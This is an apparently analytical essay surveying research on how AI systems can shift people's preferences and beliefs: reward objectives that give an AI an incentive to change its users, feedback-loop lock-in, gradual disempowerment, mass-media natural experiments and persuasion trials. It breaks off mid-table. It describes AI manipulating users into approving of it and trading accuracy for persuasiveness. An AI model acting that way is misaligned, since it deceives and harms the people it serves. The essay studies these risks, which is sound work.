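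The main example is Bob, whose AI can show him conspiracy content or do nothing at each step. The content makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, Bob scores the content −100 and doing nothing +10. As a conspiracy theorist, he scores the content +100 and doing nothing −100. In either state, he would apply his current scores to every step, including those he spends in the other state. He therefore never wants the content when he is in his natural state and always wants it when he is a conspiracy theorist.

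Suppose the AI adds up the scores that Bob gives at each step. If it shows him the content every time, its total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three, because only the first score comes from natural Bob. If it does nothing, its total is 10, then 20, then 30. Influencing Bob therefore gives a lower total over one or two steps but a higher one from the third step on. After ten steps, the total is 800 with influence and 100 without.

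The result depends on which Bob does the scoring. The totals for a three-step plan that starts with natural Bob are:

| Who scores the three steps | AI shows the content each time | AI does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −300 | +30 |
| Bob as he is at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 | +30 |
| Bob as he is at the end | +300 | +30 |

Initial Bob rejects the influence, but final Bob is delighted with it. If final Bob is the judge, a system is rewarded for influencing him even when it plans only one step ahead, because the content changes him into someone who approves of it. Carroll and colleagues think that recommender systems trained to collect clicks over time come close to judging each step by the person's preferences at that step. Training chatbots on people's comparisons of finished answers is closer to judging by the person's preferences at the end. Other researchers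 have since run experiments on whether models trained on user approval learn to influence users.

Carroll and colleagues argue that Bob's scores, even if accurate, show he is better off as a conspiracy theorist only if we can add up a person's scores over time and compare those of different selves on one scale. Philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions. Natural Bob could try to protect himself by giving the content a score of −1,000 in a ten-step plan, but conspiracy Bob could then raise his own scores, and the two could go on like this indefinitely.

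We also can't tell from the mathematics alone which Bob to trust. In another example, an AI personal trainer can nudge Diana to exercise when she is tired and scrolling on her phone. Tired Diana hates the nudges, but once she has energy she wants them, even for times when she will be tired again. Many people would side with natural Bob and energetic Diana, but Diana's scores are the same as Bob's, so no rule that uses only the numbers can do both. We would need to know more, such as what exercise does for Diana's health or whether the videos deceived Bob.

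### Eight ways to choose a judge

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that developers could give an AI whose users may change.

| Objective | What the AI tries to maximise | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Scores from the person as they are at each step | The AI gains by making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Scores for the whole period from the person as they are at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
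| Initial reward | Scores for the whole period from the person as they were at the start | The AI may lock in old views or make the later person miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | Scores from the selves the person would have had without the AI | The AI cannot help people develop better judgment, and may still gain from bad influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, but only with policies that leave the person's development as it would have been without the AI | The AI may have almost nothing left to do |
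| Myopic reward | The score for the next step only | The AI plans badly and may still gain from quick influence |
| Privileged reward | Scores from one self that the designers consider correct | The designers must already know whose judgment is right |
| ParetoUD | Improvements over doing nothing that every possible self accepts | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

Using the initial self as judge removes the AI's incentive to change the judge, but it can also preserve harmful beliefs. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when training starts, the AI will keep him one, and if he drifts back to his natural state, it will make him a conspiracy theorist again. A therapy chatbot built this way might encourage unhealthy thoughts that a patient endorsed in the first session and would later have questioned.

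Initial reward can even lead the AI to change people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, although it would not make him happy. He does nothing about it until his AI motivates him. Once he is a poet, he dislikes the life and gives it −10 at every step, but the AI keeps encouraging him because the earlier Derek would have approved. Natural shifts reward gives the same bad result, since Derek would have kept his ambition without the AI. The constrained version protects him, but in most of the paper's examples the only policy it allows is for the AI to do nothing.

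Myopic reward would stop the AI from converting natural Bob, because the first step loses 100 points. But the AI would keep showing videos to a Bob who was already converted. It would also choose clickbait, which users enjoy at first but which later makes them lose trust in the recommendations. An AI that planned further ahead would take that loss of trust into account.

Privileged reward includes proposals to serve what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, which is close to Railton's account of a person's good. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could learn these wants in practice. Researchers would have to either know exactly how bias distorts what people say and do, or put people into an ideal state of mind and ask them.

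ParetoUD is the paper's own proposal. UD stands for unambiguous desirability. A policy passes this test only if every self the person could become considers it at least as good as doing nothing. From the policies that pass, the designers choose one that is Pareto efficient, meaning no other passing policy is better for one self without being worse for another. The AI may influence people, but only in ways all their possible selves accept. For both Bob and Diana, doing nothing is the only policy that passes.

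Under the proposal, an AI that could persuade its users to change in more ways may be able to do less for them, because every self it could produce has a veto. This includes selves that would exist only if the AI manipulated someone. If an AI could talk a patient into hating all medicine, the patient's medicine-hating self could block it from recommending an antibiotic.

### Long horizons

Developers might hope to prevent harmful influence by limiting how far ahead an AI plans. Carroll and colleagues' Theorem 1 supports part of this idea. It covers cases with two cognitive states, where chance plays no part and one particular action permanently moves the person from the first state to the second. If the long-run average reward after the change is even slightly higher than the best average available without it, then over a long enough period, every policy that maximizes real-time reward will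 change the person.

This is because the loss from changing someone is limited but the gain continues. If winning a user over causes 500 points of annoyance and then raises their ratings by one point a day, the total gain exceeds the loss after 500 days. Strong objections from the user at the start only delay that point.

The theorem does not show that real users meet its conditions. People can change back, and they may resent an adviser who has spent months trying to change them. Shorter planning horizons are not a general solution, as the clickbait example shows. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the best horizon depends on the kind of influence, so a horizon that prevents one kind may encourage another.

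### Putting the person's state into the model

An engineer might object that all this is unnecessary, because a standard Markov decision process can treat Bob's cognitive state as part of the state of the world and use a single reward function that depends on it. The AI would then know Bob's current cognitive state at every step.

Carroll and colleagues reply that this can mean two things. If the single function uses Bob's current scores at each step, the engineer has chosen real-time reward, with all its faults. If it does not, the engineer still has to decide how to count the scores of different Bobs. Carroll and colleagues also prove that an ordinary decision process can represent any of these objectives, if necessary by including the whole history in the state. Writing the problem as a decision process therefore does not help the engineer choose among them.

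Better data would not help with this choice either. Carroll and colleagues assume that designers know exactly how each possible self would score every action, and how each action changes the person. Real cases are harder because designers would have to estimate both. But the assumption makes the conclusion stronger, because it means a designer could know Bob's opinions at every moment, with and without the AI, and still not know whether the change was for the better.

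### The no-AI baseline as a formal device

Carroll and colleagues build their no-AI baseline from an inaction policy, under which the AI never acts. The natural reward evolution is the set of paths the person's cognitive state might take under this policy, with the probability of each. An AI influences the person if it changes any of these probabilities. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal for that objective influences the person.

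This definition covers accidental influence as well as deliberate persuasion, but it doesn't separate good influence from bad. A tutor who corrects a false belief about vaccines and a video that creates one both count. The baseline isn't necessarily a good standard either, since a person may become lonely, addicted or prejudiced without that influence.

It can also be unclear what counts as doing nothing. A video site has to show something when a user opens it. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the inactive choice because a site that ranked items by users' votes would probably show it, though they admit this is somewhat arbitrary. The problem is worse for a whole society. They suggest their model could cover changing social norms if the reward function represented the combined preferences of a group. But the baseline would then be a society without the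 AI, and no one can observe that society once nearly everyone uses the AI.

### Acceptable help without a theory of the best

Carroll and colleagues don't conclude that AI systems should never influence people. Teaching and therapy are useful because they change people. The researchers point out that we often help each other in acceptable ways, although we have no agreed theory of how to help someone whose wishes change. They compare this to voting, where theorists have proved that no method of combining people's preferences has every property we would like, yet countries still hold elections.

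This is a good reply to anyone who thinks AI developers must solve the philosophy first. A good teacher can avoid lying to a student without knowing which of the student's future selves has authority. But human helpers have other people around them who can object, and an AI adviser that nearly everyone uses may shape those people's views too.

### Limits on influence

Developers could instead allow a limited amount of influence. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, regard influence on preferences as unavoidable and often desirable. They criticise ParetoUD because it would probably recommend inaction in most real situations. In their proposal, an AI tries to improve people's wellbeing, as best it can estimate it, using only policies that meet certain constraints.

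One constraint limits influence directly. At each step, designers measure the distance between the preferences they expect under the AI's policy and those they expect under a baseline policy. The distance at any step must not exceed a cap, δmax, nor the sum over all steps a budget, B. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing a teaching system with a human tutor, so the baseline need not be the absence of AI.

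Suppose a number from 0 to 1 represents how willing a person is to defer to AI. It would stay at 0.30 under the baseline but is 0.34 every month with the AI. The distance of 0.04 each month is within a cap of 0.05, but it would use up a budget of 0.40 in ten months. A budget is therefore useful if the worry is slow drift, because even a small change can use it up if the change is permanent.

Kanwal and Tran describe the cap as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula limits the distance from the baseline at each moment. A sudden jump to 0.34 would pass, while a very slow rise to 0.36 would fail. The formula also compares expected values, so if an AI was equally likely to make the person much more or much less willing to defer, the two possibilities could cancel out to a measured influence of zero. Designers could fix both problems by also measuring the change from one step to the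 next and comparing the whole range of possible outcomes.

Two of Kanwal and Tran's other constraints concern who judges the result. Reflective endorsement requires that the person, looking back at the end, does not have too much regret about what happened. Conspiracy Bob would easily meet this constraint, so it depends on the influence limit to prevent manipulation. Epistemic integrity requires that errors in the factual beliefs behind people's preferences do not grow on average. Designers could often check this against ground truth, and Kanwal and Tran explicitly exclude moral disagreement from it.

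No mathematical result determines the cap, the budget or the baseline. Kanwal and Tran accept that these choices are partly ethical, and that a baseline of no intervention is a poor guide where people's existing preferences involve discrimination, addiction or violence. An influence limit also restricts good changes as much as bad ones.

### Feedback loops and lock-in

People also influence AI, because developers train language models on what people write and prefer. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) model both directions of influence together in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. They use "lock-in" to mean a state in which some ideas or values dominate and persist while the alternatives are marginal or gone.

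In the model, one AI and N − 1 users try to estimate an unknown number μ, such as the share of medical questions that doctors get wrong. In every round, each user makes a new measurement of μ, which contains random error. Users combine their own measurements with the AI's latest estimate, and the AI forms its estimate by combining the users' estimates. The AI weights each user's stated confidence by λ1, and each user weights the AI's stated confidence by λ2. A weight of 1 counts the other's confidence in full, and a weight of 0.1 counts a tenth of it.

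The users' one mistake is treating the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it already contains their own evidence. They therefore count that evidence twice and become too confident. The AI then learns from their overconfidence and passes it on to everyone.

Whether this matters depends on (N − 1)λ1λ2. With 100 users and both weights at 0.1, the AI adds up a tenth of each user's confidence, for a total of ten times one user's confidence. Each user then takes a tenth of that total and gets back as much as they contributed, so the product is 1. With both weights at 0.2, the product is 4. Confidence then quadruples on every trip round the loop while real evidence accumulates at a steady rate, so new measurements soon have almost no effect. With both weights at 0.05, the product is 0.25, so the repeated confidence fades and new evidence outweighs it.

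Qiu and colleagues prove that the group's estimate converges to the truth if the product is at most 1, and has zero chance of doing so if the product is above 1. They ran 15 simulations at each of three values of the product. The estimates approached the truth at 0.9, approached it with too much confidence at 1.0, and settled on a wrong value in every run at 1.1. The same result holds for any network of trust in which loops amplify confidence.

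The proof shows that the group stops learning, but not that its answer is far from the truth. If 100 users make independent errors, their early errors partly cancel out, so the locked-in estimate may be quite accurate. A large error is more likely if the early errors all point the same way, for instance because everyone read the same misleading article. The weights also matter more than the number of users alone. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each person's opinion less weight as a group grows, so a large population does not automatically cross the threshold. Fact-checking, or AI abilities that do not come from human opinion, could also weaken the loop.

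They also simulated the loop in ordinary language. A small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people with views taken from an online debating forum on four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations. The same model played an authority that summarised everyone's views. The simulated people consulted this authority and revised their views. Over 200 rounds, views on all four topics converged near one end of the scale. But the simulated people had instructions about how much to trust the authority and received no new evidence from outside. Because one model played every part, its own tendencies may also explain some of the convergence.

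The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues studied WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT over about a year. The variety of concepts related to morality, politics or religion in users' messages fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the study's main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of the three dates when a new version replaced an old one. In a separate analysis of the most active users, all six measures pointed towards less variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and don't know why the drops occurred. A fall in variety could also mean that people had dropped some bad ideas.

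*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (2026) models people who repeatedly adjust their beliefs towards those of others in their social network. An AI trained on the population's beliefs feeds its own signal back to them. The paper compares the consensus people eventually reach with and without the AI to see whether the AI improves or worsens what they learn.

Qiu and colleagues also apply their hypothesis to values, and mention slavery and racism as harmful views on which a population might converge. Their theorem does not support this extension, because it assumes a true value μ that people keep measuring for themselves. That assumption suits questions such as how often doctors make mistakes. To apply the theorem to a norm about deferring to AI, researchers would have to specify what μ is and how people observe it. If Railton is right, discontent might serve as a noisy measurement of how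 badly a norm treats people. Under the model, users who trust an AI's reassurance too much could then stop learning from their own frustration. If there is no such μ, researchers can still measure how fast views converge, but they cannot call the result an error.

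## Historical evidence on how norms and beliefs are corrected

If a norm leads people to neglect their crops or desert their allies, they may starve or lose a war, whatever they think of the norm. Researchers who study cultural evolution see this as a kind of selection, in which groups with harmful ways of life shrink or disappear and groups with useful ones grow. Such selection would be an outcome test with a standard independent of people's beliefs, because persuasion can't feed a starving group. But it is slow, and it tests whether a way of life survives, which doesn't establish whether it is good.

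### Culture that needs human hosts

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to AI. It argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step, without any AI seizing power. It treats ideas, practices and values as cultural variants that compete to be copied. Some spread because they help people, as recipes and ways of settling disputes do. Others spread by exploiting psychological weaknesses or forcing people to take part. Until now, both kinds have needed people to remember them and pass them on, so a variant that badly harmed the people who held it tended to disappear when their community lost out to others. The paper considers this an imperfect guardrail, since harmful ideas can last a long time if they also bring some benefit.

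Jan Kulveit gives an example in a later essay, *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* (2026). In 1856 Nongqawuse, a young Xhosa woman in southern Africa, had a vision that if her people killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would rise, bring better cattle and drive out the British. A cattle disease was already spreading, which made the prophecy more believable. The Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle, and a year later about 40,000 people had starved to death. As far as Kulveit can tell, nobody believes the prophecy today.

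The prophecy was a factual claim that proved false within about a year. Events could not so clearly refute a norm such as "people should obey prophets." One reader of the essay pointed out that there are more than nine million Xhosa today. Because the people outlived the belief, the case is better evidence that survivors abandon a belief that has ruined them than that selection removes whole groups.

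Kulveit and colleagues expect the guardrail to weaken once AI systems can create, spread and select cultural material themselves. Kulveit compares this to a virus that jumps between species. A virus that depends on people to spread does badly if it kills them too quickly, but nothing limits how deadly it is to us if it lives mainly in another species. Similarly, an idea that spreads mainly among AIs could survive no matter how much it harms people.

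A small example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts became training data for later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that other companies' models, such as Llama 3.1 405B, fall into similar behaviour after a few lines of prompting. The character did little harm. It spread partly because machines could reproduce it easily. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to speed up cultural change by generating and testing far more variants than people can, which would leave societies less time to learn which ones to resist.

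The reader who pointed out how many Xhosa there are today also thought that Kulveit's argument proves too much, because most of the world's ideas don't need Xhosa people to spread, yet world culture has not evolved to be as bad as possible for the Xhosa. Someone replied that if ideas don't need a group to spread, their spread shouldn't depend on whether they help or harm it. That is enough to remove the limit on harm, but it gives no reason to expect very harmful ideas to be common.

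People can also steer culture on purpose, through means that Kulveit and colleagues say include education, criticism and content moderation, but these depend on people's judgment. In a footnote, they admit that culture is harder to analyse than the economy because it shapes the preferences it is supposed to serve. The modern Western view that individual freedom is central to a good life would have seemed wrong or made no sense in many earlier societies. Kulveit and colleagues think we can still study how cultural patterns affect human welfare. This is convincing for hunger and disease, but less so for the value of making one's own decisions, because people's views on how much that contributes to welfare are part of the culture being studied.

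### How long selection between groups takes

Some of the best numbers on the speed of this selection come from New Guinea, where Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson (1995) used anthropologists' records to work out how often clans died out. According to Peter Turchin's *The New Guinea Puzzle*, they found that between 1.6 and 31.3 per cent of clans disappeared in each 25-year generation, depending on the ethnic group, with a median of 16.7 per cent.

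This rate can be used to estimate how long a protective norm takes to spread. Suppose 10 per cent of clans have a norm that fully protects them from extinction, the other clans die out at the median rate, and the surviving clans replace the lost ones in proportion to their numbers. The ratio of clans with the norm to clans without it then grows by a fifth each generation, so the norm takes about 24 generations, or 600 years, to spread from 10 to 90 per cent of clans. If the norm only halves the risk of extinction, from 20 to 10 per cent per generation, this takes more than 900 years.

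Even this may be too fast for norms that many clans share. Turchin, who studies the history of large societies, points out that clans are very small and that New Guinea's wars were mostly between clans that spoke the same language. Whole language groups rarely replaced one another, which is why the island still has more than 1,000 languages. One anthropologist estimated that 35 per cent of men among the Mae Enga, one of the peoples in the data, died from causes related to war, but Turchin concludes that these deaths did very little to select between larger cultures. If a norm of deferring to AI spread across many countries, competition between neighbouring towns or companies would not test it either.

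Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2003) explain in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation* that when a New Guinea clan disappeared, most of its members survived and fled to other clans, which took them in. A clan's way of life could therefore end without all its people dying. But they also say that the New Guinea records contain little information about which cultural variants selection might have favoured, so the figures on how often clans lost don't show that the losers had worse norms.

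The Nuer and the Dinka, two cattle-keeping peoples in what is now South Sudan, are a better-documented case. The Nuer's customs about bridewealth, the payment a groom's family makes to the bride's, helped them maintain larger tribes and so bring more fighters to a dispute. In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries they expanded rapidly into Dinka land. Selection can evidently work faster than the clan figures suggest when a custom gives a large military advantage. However, a cruel society with more soldiers can defeat a kinder one and spread its norms, so the Nuer's victories aren't evidence that their marriages were happier or their customs fairer.

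### Robin Hanson on cultural drift

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that even this slow test has almost stopped working. In *Our Big Oops*, he writes that three centuries ago the world had hundreds of thousands of largely independent peasant cultures, which changed slowly and often faced war, famine and disease. If one took up harmful ways, its neighbours soon replaced it. Since then, he argues, these cultures have merged into a few hundred national ones, and then into a single culture shared by elites worldwide. Because of peace and wealth, cultures now rarely die. Meanwhile, living conditions change quickly, and activists change norms for reasons that have little to do with survival. Hanson calls the result cultural drift.

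He thinks technology and business practices still improve, because a single company can try a new method and go bankrupt if it fails. He worries about drift in norms that people can't easily vary on their own because everyone around them expects conformity. He sees falling birth rates as the most plausible sign of this drift, and also mentions rising mental illness and excessive regulation.

Hanson thinks the main remaining selection pressure is that some groups have more children than others. His examples are the Amish and the Haredim, insular religious communities that he says double every twenty years. At that rate, a group of 400,000 would need almost 300 years to reach 8 billion, so even growth this fast would take centuries to correct a norm that most of the world shares.

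A post called *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* raises the question of whose standards make drift a problem. If the Amish replace today's liberal societies, selection will have worked as it should. Hanson describes this as a loss of liberality and innovation, but these are losses by the standards of the culture that would disappear. He replied in the comments that people value things about their culture and so have reason to keep it alive, as Romans who liked Roman culture had reason to prevent Christian culture from replacing it. This is a sensible reply, but it means that Hanson wants his culture to survive because he already thinks parts of it are good, and doesn't treat survival as the measure of a good culture.

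*Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay by someone who had interviewed Hanson, is more doubtful about his forecast that a shrinking population will bring innovation almost to a halt. Hanson relies partly on a model by the economist Charles Jones, who says its results are not a forecast. Boyd and Richerson also expect less harm, because universities and research institutions have made progress less dependent on population size. Hanson thinks Boyd has overlooked the relevant economics. He accepts that AI could replace the missing innovators if it arrives in time, though this would not by itself correct anyone's norms.

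### Competition among AIs

Hanson became somewhat more hopeful in *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* (2026). Most people don't want markets to control much more of human life, but he thinks they may let markets control much of the world of AIs. Competition for profit could then select among AI cultures strongly enough to end cultural drift. He thinks people might prevent this, either by protecting AIs they love from markets or by forcing AIs they fear to follow human culture.

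*Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* discusses the conditions for selection. Selection pressure would probably be strong, because people could make digital minds faster than the economy grows, pushing the wages of digital minds down to subsistence. Groups of AIs with bad norms could then fail as poor farming communities once did. Variety is less certain, because cheap communication would draw digital minds towards a single culture, although different groups might handle the change from humans to AIs differently.

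Hanson, like Kulveit and colleagues, expects selection among AIs to favour whatever helps AI cultures persist and spread. He hopes for something very close to what they fear, and they add that nothing in this process protects people. A reader of Hanson's post objected that he uses "adaptive" in several senses. An AI culture well adapted to making profits need not help human culture spread or humans survive. If the reader is right, competition among AIs would restore outcome feedback on which AI cultures make money, but not on whether human norms had become better or worse.

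In *The End of Culture*, Hanson also proposes replacing accidental cultural variation and selection with deliberate steering. He rejects collapsing society or splitting the world into many insular units as terrible or infeasible. Steering could be much faster than waiting for cultures to fail, but the people who steer would need some idea of where to go, and they would get it from the same culture that Hanson thinks has drifted.

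### A model of group selection and AI use

*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) models whether competition between groups could lead people to use AI in a better way. It compares complement users, who ask an AI for suggestions but do most of the work themselves, with substitute users, who let the AI produce most of it.

In each round of the model, people try to copy the most skilled person they can find. Most do worse than the person they copy, but a few do better, and the next round of learners copies them. α sets how far the typical learner falls short, and β sets how widely results vary. AI reduces both, and substitute use reduces them more. The table applies the reductions from the paper's main comparison to illustrative starting values of α = 5 and β = 1, for 1,000 learners who all copy the same person.

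| Use of AI | α | β | Average learner, compared with the person copied | Best of 1,000 learners, compared with the person copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 1.00 | −4.4 | +2.5 |
| Complement | 4.0 | 0.95 | −3.5 | +3.1 |
| Substitute | 2.5 | 0.50 | −2.2 | +1.2 |

Substitute use is best for the average learner, who ends up only 2.2 points behind. But because the results vary so little, the best learner gains only 1.2 points, compared with 3.1 under complement use, and learners in the next round have a weaker person to copy. In Zhong and colleagues' simulation, the population that adopted substitute use was ahead at first, but the one that adopted complement use overtook it after 18 rounds.

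People in the model also copy each other's way of using AI, and they are more likely to copy someone with higher skill. If everyone mixes freely, substitute use takes over because its users do better in the short run. Zhong and colleagues also divided 1,000 simulated people into three groups. At the start, nobody in the first group used AI, 10 per cent of the second were complement users, and 10 per cent of the third were substitute users. When 85 per cent of contacts were reserved for people's own group, complement use spread through all three groups in an example run. In a larger set of runs with different settings, complement use prevailed only when that share was above about 90 per cent. With weaker boundaries, substitute use spread into the other groups before the long-run advantage of complement use appeared.

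Zhong and colleagues recommend preserving boundaries between organisations and training a wider variety of AI models. They acknowledge that the theory of cultural learning they build on lacks strong empirical support, and that they assume a single AI whose effect on learning never changes. It may also be hard to keep 90 per cent of contacts within a group when people everywhere can see each other's work online.

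In the model, everyone accepts the same score for skill, so a more skilled group is better off by definition. That assumption is reasonable for solving equations and perhaps for building boats. A norm about when to overrule an AI has no such score, so people could not easily see which group to copy. They would probably copy the richer or larger group, even though its norm might have little to do with its success.

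### Natural experiments on mass media

The spread of radio and television also provides historical evidence on a shorter time scale. Broadcasts reached some places before others, often for reasons that had little to do with what people there believed. Researchers can therefore treat the spread as a natural experiment and compare places that a broadcast reached early, late or never, using those without it as the unexposed group.

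In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) used this method to study the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, which killed between half a million and a million people. The radio station RTLM called for the extermination of the Tutsi minority and told listeners that the new government would not punish the killers. Rwanda is very hilly, so one village might receive the station while a similar village behind a ridge did not. Yanagizawa-Drott calculated how much of each village's area had reception and compared this with the number of its people whom local courts later prosecuted for violence. The courts prosecuted about 509,000 people in the whole country.

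An increase of one standard deviation in radio coverage, or about 23 per cent of a village's area, was associated with 12 to 13 per cent more participation in the violence. Yanagizawa-Drott estimates that the station caused about 51,000 people to take part, or 10 per cent of the total. Reception of another station, which did not call for genocide, had no effect. This suggests that the content of the broadcasts mattered and that villages with good reception were not simply more violent.

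The station also affected villages that could not hear it. Yanagizawa-Drott estimates that it drew 6,000 people into militia violence in the villages it reached and another 16,000 through the influence of neighbouring villages. Interviews with perpetrators suggest that it persuaded a few local leaders, who then recruited people face to face.

Gordon Danning disputes Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate of 10 per cent in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* (2018). He points out that reception is not the same as listening. Several similar studies used surveys or radio subscriptions to check that people with better reception listened or watched more, and he thinks the evidence on Rwandans' listening habits weakens the result. In the median village, only a tenth of the area had reception. Danning also found that reception data did not help predict violence in villages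 left out of the calculation. This does not refute Yanagizawa-Drott, because a real cause with a modest effect can add little to a prediction. But together with the doubts about listening, it is a good reason not to rely on the 10 per cent figure.

RTLM's broadcasts ended only when a rebel army defeated the Rwandan government in July 1994. An international tribunal later found the station's founders guilty of instigating genocide. The soldiers who stopped the broadcasts and the judges who condemned them were therefore people RTLM had not persuaded. If everyone in the world had believed RTLM, there might have been no one to stop or condemn it.

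### Television and family size in Brazil

The change in Brazil was peaceful, and whether it was good is much harder to judge. The network Rede Globo produced almost all of the country's soap operas, which showed families much smaller than real Brazilian ones. Globo entered different parts of the country at different times. In *Soap Operas and Fertility*, La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012) used census data from 1970 to 1991 and found that women in areas with the Globo signal had significantly fewer children. The effect was strongest among poorer women and women in the middle and late childbearing years. The age pattern suggests that women stopped having children sooner.

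La Ferrara and colleagues found no sign that their result arose because Globo went first to places where families were already shrinking. They also used the names parents gave their children and the content of the novelas to show that the stories had an effect beyond that of television in general.

This is strong evidence about opinion, or at least about what people did, but it does not show whether the fall in births was good. The novelas may have shown women that a life they already wanted was possible, or they may have made them want something new. A woman who had two children instead of four might have had more money and time for each, and been glad of it. But she would be judging by a view of family life that the novelas had helped to form. Hanson regards low fertility as the most plausible sign that modern culture is failing, while many of the women might regard it as one of the best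 things that happened to them. They could agree on every number in the census and still disagree, because Hanson is asking whether a culture will last, not whether the women's lives went well.

### Votes and existing attitudes

Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan (2007) compared towns where cable companies already carried Fox News, a conservative American channel, with towns where they did not yet carry it, and found that the channel increased the Republican share of the vote. Election results are an unusually good record of what people chose. But they don't show whether viewers became better informed, and Republicans and Democrats will probably disagree about whether the change was an improvement.

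Media don't always move people in the direction the broadcaster wants. Danning describes research finding that Nazi radio increased denunciations of Jews in parts of Germany where anti-Semitism had long been strong but reduced them where it had been weak. Another study he cites found no link between West German television reception and protests in East Germany. If an AI had similarly mixed effects, a national average could hide them, and researchers would need to compare many separate places to find them.

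### What happens when everyone is exposed

These studies were possible only because the media spread unevenly. Suppose that women in two regions have an average of four children, and television reaches the first region ten years before the second. After those ten years, the average is 3.2 in the first region and 3.6 in the second. If the regions are otherwise alike, television caused 0.4 of the first region's fall, and the other 0.4 would have happened anyway. If television had reached both regions on the same day, researchers would see a fall of 0.8 in both and could not tell how much of it television caused.

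An AI company can release a new model to users in most countries on the same day. Some people will not use it because they have no internet connection, their government has banned it or they dislike AI. These people already differed from users before the release, so comparing the two groups does not isolate the AI's effect. Comparing heavy users with light users has the same problem, because someone who consults an AI ten times a day may have been unusually willing to defer to it from the start.

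People who don't use the AI may still pick up its ideas from friends, teachers and newspapers, just as Rwandans in villages without reception were influenced by their neighbours. Suppose an AI raises approval of deferring to AI by 20 percentage points among users and by 12 points among non-users who talk to them. Comparing the two groups would show an effect of only 8 points. The more an influence spreads through a society, the more such a comparison underestimates it.

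Slow changes are the hardest to measure. The Brazilian study could use two decades of census data because Globo took years to cover the country. If a new AI reaches the last region two years after the first, researchers can compare regions with and without it for only two years. A norm about how much children should rely on AI might take twenty years to change, and by then every region would have had the AI for at least eighteen years.

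Having fewer separate groups would therefore weaken both of the ways culture has been tested in the past, because selection requires groups with different norms and natural experiments require groups with different exposure. Governments and companies could preserve some differences in exposure by releasing AI products to regions at different times, in random order. Researchers can also create small unexposed groups by randomly assigning people to use an AI or go without it. But a person who goes without AI for a month still lives among people who use it, so the comparison would miss any change in norms that had already reached both groups.

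## Randomised experiments on AI and people's opinions

Most randomised trials of AI persuasion test a single conversation. Suppose researchers randomly assign 1,000 people to discuss rent control with a chatbot that argues for it, and another 1,000 to discuss gardening. If support for rent control then averages 58 out of 100 in the first group and 50 in the second, the conversation raised support by about 8 points, because chance rarely produces such a gap between groups this large. The gardening group provides the no-AI baseline, at least while the trial lasts.

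Such trials measure people's opinions well. If researchers also check the AI's claims, they can tell how accurate its persuasive arguments were.

### Persuasion and accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models for nine minutes on average, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers instructed the models to argue for a set position on one of 707 issues, and balanced left-wing and right-wing positions. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

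A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 shifted people's opinions by 11.8 points compared with the control group. Conversations with a model were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. A month after one of the experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained.

Training and instructions mattered more than the size of the model. Using ten times as much computing power to train a model added about 1.6 points. Telling models to use facts and evidence, rather than only to be as persuasive as possible, raised the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Giving models information about each participant added less than half a point. In general, models were more persuasive when they made more checkable claims.

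Hackenburg and colleagues then used an AI fact-checker to rate the accuracy of 466,769 of these claims. On a sample, its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. The researchers counted 81 per cent of the claims as accurate, but changes that made a model more persuasive tended to make it less accurate.

| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims that were accurate (percentage points) |
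|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Picking the reply that a second model expects to persuade most (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on about 9,000 persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3, possibly chance | +4.9 |
| Telling a model to make facts up | −0.7, possibly chance | −2.5 |

Telling a model to make facts up did not make it more persuasive, so the false claims were probably a by-product and not the cause of its success. A model that has to produce 25 facts in a short conversation may run out of true ones. The researchers estimate that an AI with all the most persuasive features would shift people's opinions by 15.9 points, and that about 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent in the average condition.

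These results support Christiano's worry about goals that are easy to measure. A developer can find out within minutes whether a reply changed someone's mind, and can train a model to change minds more often. The developer would learn that the replies were becoming less accurate only by checking their facts separately.

### Comparisons with human experts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people in typed conversations. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether their partner was human. The skilled people included debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, researched them for about eight hours and could win prizes of up to £1,000.

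| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
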